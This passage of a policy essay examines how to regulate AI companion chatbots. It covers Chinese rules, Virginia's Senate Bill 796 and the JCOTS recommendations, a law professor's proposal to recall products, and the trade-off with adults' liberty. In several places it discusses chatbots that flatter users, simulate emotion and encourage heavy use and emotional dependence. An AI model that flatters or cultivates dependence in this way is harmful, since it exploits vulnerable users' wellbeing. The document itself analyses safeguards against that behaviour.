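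A rule partly about finding people at risk therefore led to a sudden change for everyone, with the same kind of distress that followed Replika's update and the loss of GPT-4o. Users protested about their lost chat histories. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes how one woman, Li Linlin, cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. Press reports can't show how many people were badly affected, or whether they later spent more time with others.

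There is also little evidence yet on compliance. JCOTS's August 2026 list of American lawsuits and investigations includes several against chatbot companies, but none under New York's or California's companion law. In California, companies must start filing annual reports with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on 1 July 2027, according to Bass, Berry & Sims, a law firm. These reports will count referrals to crisis services, so they will reveal little about dependence. China's safety assessments must cover how many people use a service, for how long and at what ages. That information would be useful to researchers, but the Measures require companies to give it only to the authorities.

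### Virginia's proposed defaults

In early 2026, Virginia's legislature considered Senate Bill 796, which would have required chatbot operators with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide to identify when someone was developing emotional dependence and to reduce the risk. The state could have sought up to $50,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. The bill would also have required a notice every 30 minutes that the chatbot wasn't human. Colin would have seen that notice about eight times a night.

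The legislature sent the bill to JCOTS for study, and the commission's August report leaves the detection duty out of its recommendations. It proposes break reminders for all users every two hours, a summary of use after each session, and a ban on designs that make it hard to leave. By default, chatbots would flatter less, avoid presenting themselves as human and refuse romantic conversations. Adults who wanted a warmer chatbot would have to create an account and choose it. This approach sets the same defaults for all users and avoids assessing each one's mental state.

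JCOTS doesn't explain why it left detection out, but its broader argument supports changing the product. It concludes that the risks come from features such as flattery and simulated emotion, which general-purpose and companion chatbots share. It concedes there is little evidence that these features cause harm across a whole population, and proposes reviewing the data a year after any law takes effect.

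Some of the details may go too far. JCOTS suggests that the default model might avoid personal pronouns and any imitation of empathy. That sounds closer to the coldest model in the British trial, which drew the most negative reactions, than to the moderately cool one. JCOTS also suggests exempting chatbots that can't remember earlier conversations, although memory had no detectable effect on most outcomes in that trial. Another possible ground for exemption, a three-hour limit on continuous use, would at least directly affect someone like Colin.

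### Treating companions like medicines

Bernstein, a law professor, would require companies to prove, before launching an AI companion, that it has safeguards, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. Regulators could also recall products already in use, and companies would have to report harms and changes such as rising hours of use. Because chatbots are software, a company could recall one remotely, as carmakers already do for some faults, and restore it once it was safe.

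Her most urgent proposal concerns children. She argues that bills to ban companions for minors would work like product recalls, since a company could redesign its product and bring it back. As with Scotland's minimum price for alcohol, the same requirements would apply to every competitor, so a company that made its chatbot less engaging would have much less reason to fear losing customers to one that hadn't.

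A company would have difficulty proving before launch that its product was safe. If 0.15% of users become attached, a trial with 3,000 people would include only four or five of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a product that doubled that rate, a company would need roughly 16,000 people in each of two groups, and would have to follow them long enough for attachment to develop. A smaller trial could test milder effects, as the British one did, but approval on that basis wouldn't establish that the product was safe for Colin. Regulators would have to rely mainly on monitoring after launch, which Bernstein also considers essential.

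She relies on claims about harm that are stronger than the evidence supports. For example, she cites Phang and colleagues as finding that heavy use increases loneliness, but their trial couldn't establish that.

### What adults could lose

The main argument against these restrictions is that many adults find talking to an AI valuable. About 14% of American adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited by JCOTS. OpenAI's 0.15% figure describes a different population, but it seems clear that far more people seek comfort from chatbots than become attached to them.

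JCOTS describes studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, depression and anxiety. Most were small and lasted only days or weeks, and in one study of chatbots built to treat mental health conditions, the benefit had almost vanished by the third month. Bernstein cites in a footnote a survey of students who used Replika, in which 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Self-reports can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. But if even some of them are accurate, a regulator that withdrew the product would have to take into account the harm to those people.

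Another argument, from liberty, doesn't depend on the size of the benefit. An adult may prefer an evening with an AI to an evening alone, and others may have no good reason to stop them. In the United States this could become a constitutional objection, because the First Amendment protects receiving speech as well as speaking. Bernstein replies that courts have so far declined to treat companions' output as protected speech, and that her rules concern how a product works, not the content of its output.

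These objections are stronger against some measures than others. A reminder barely interferes with an adult who wants to carry on. Virginia's defaults would let people keep a warm companion if they asked for one, though someone in distress might not find the setting. A recall would take the companion away until the company had fixed it. Bernstein accepts that recalls for adults might have to be narrower than those for children, aimed at products that encourage suicide or induce psychosis. Her brief also leaves out AI used for therapy or for the care of older people, where losing a companion might matter most.
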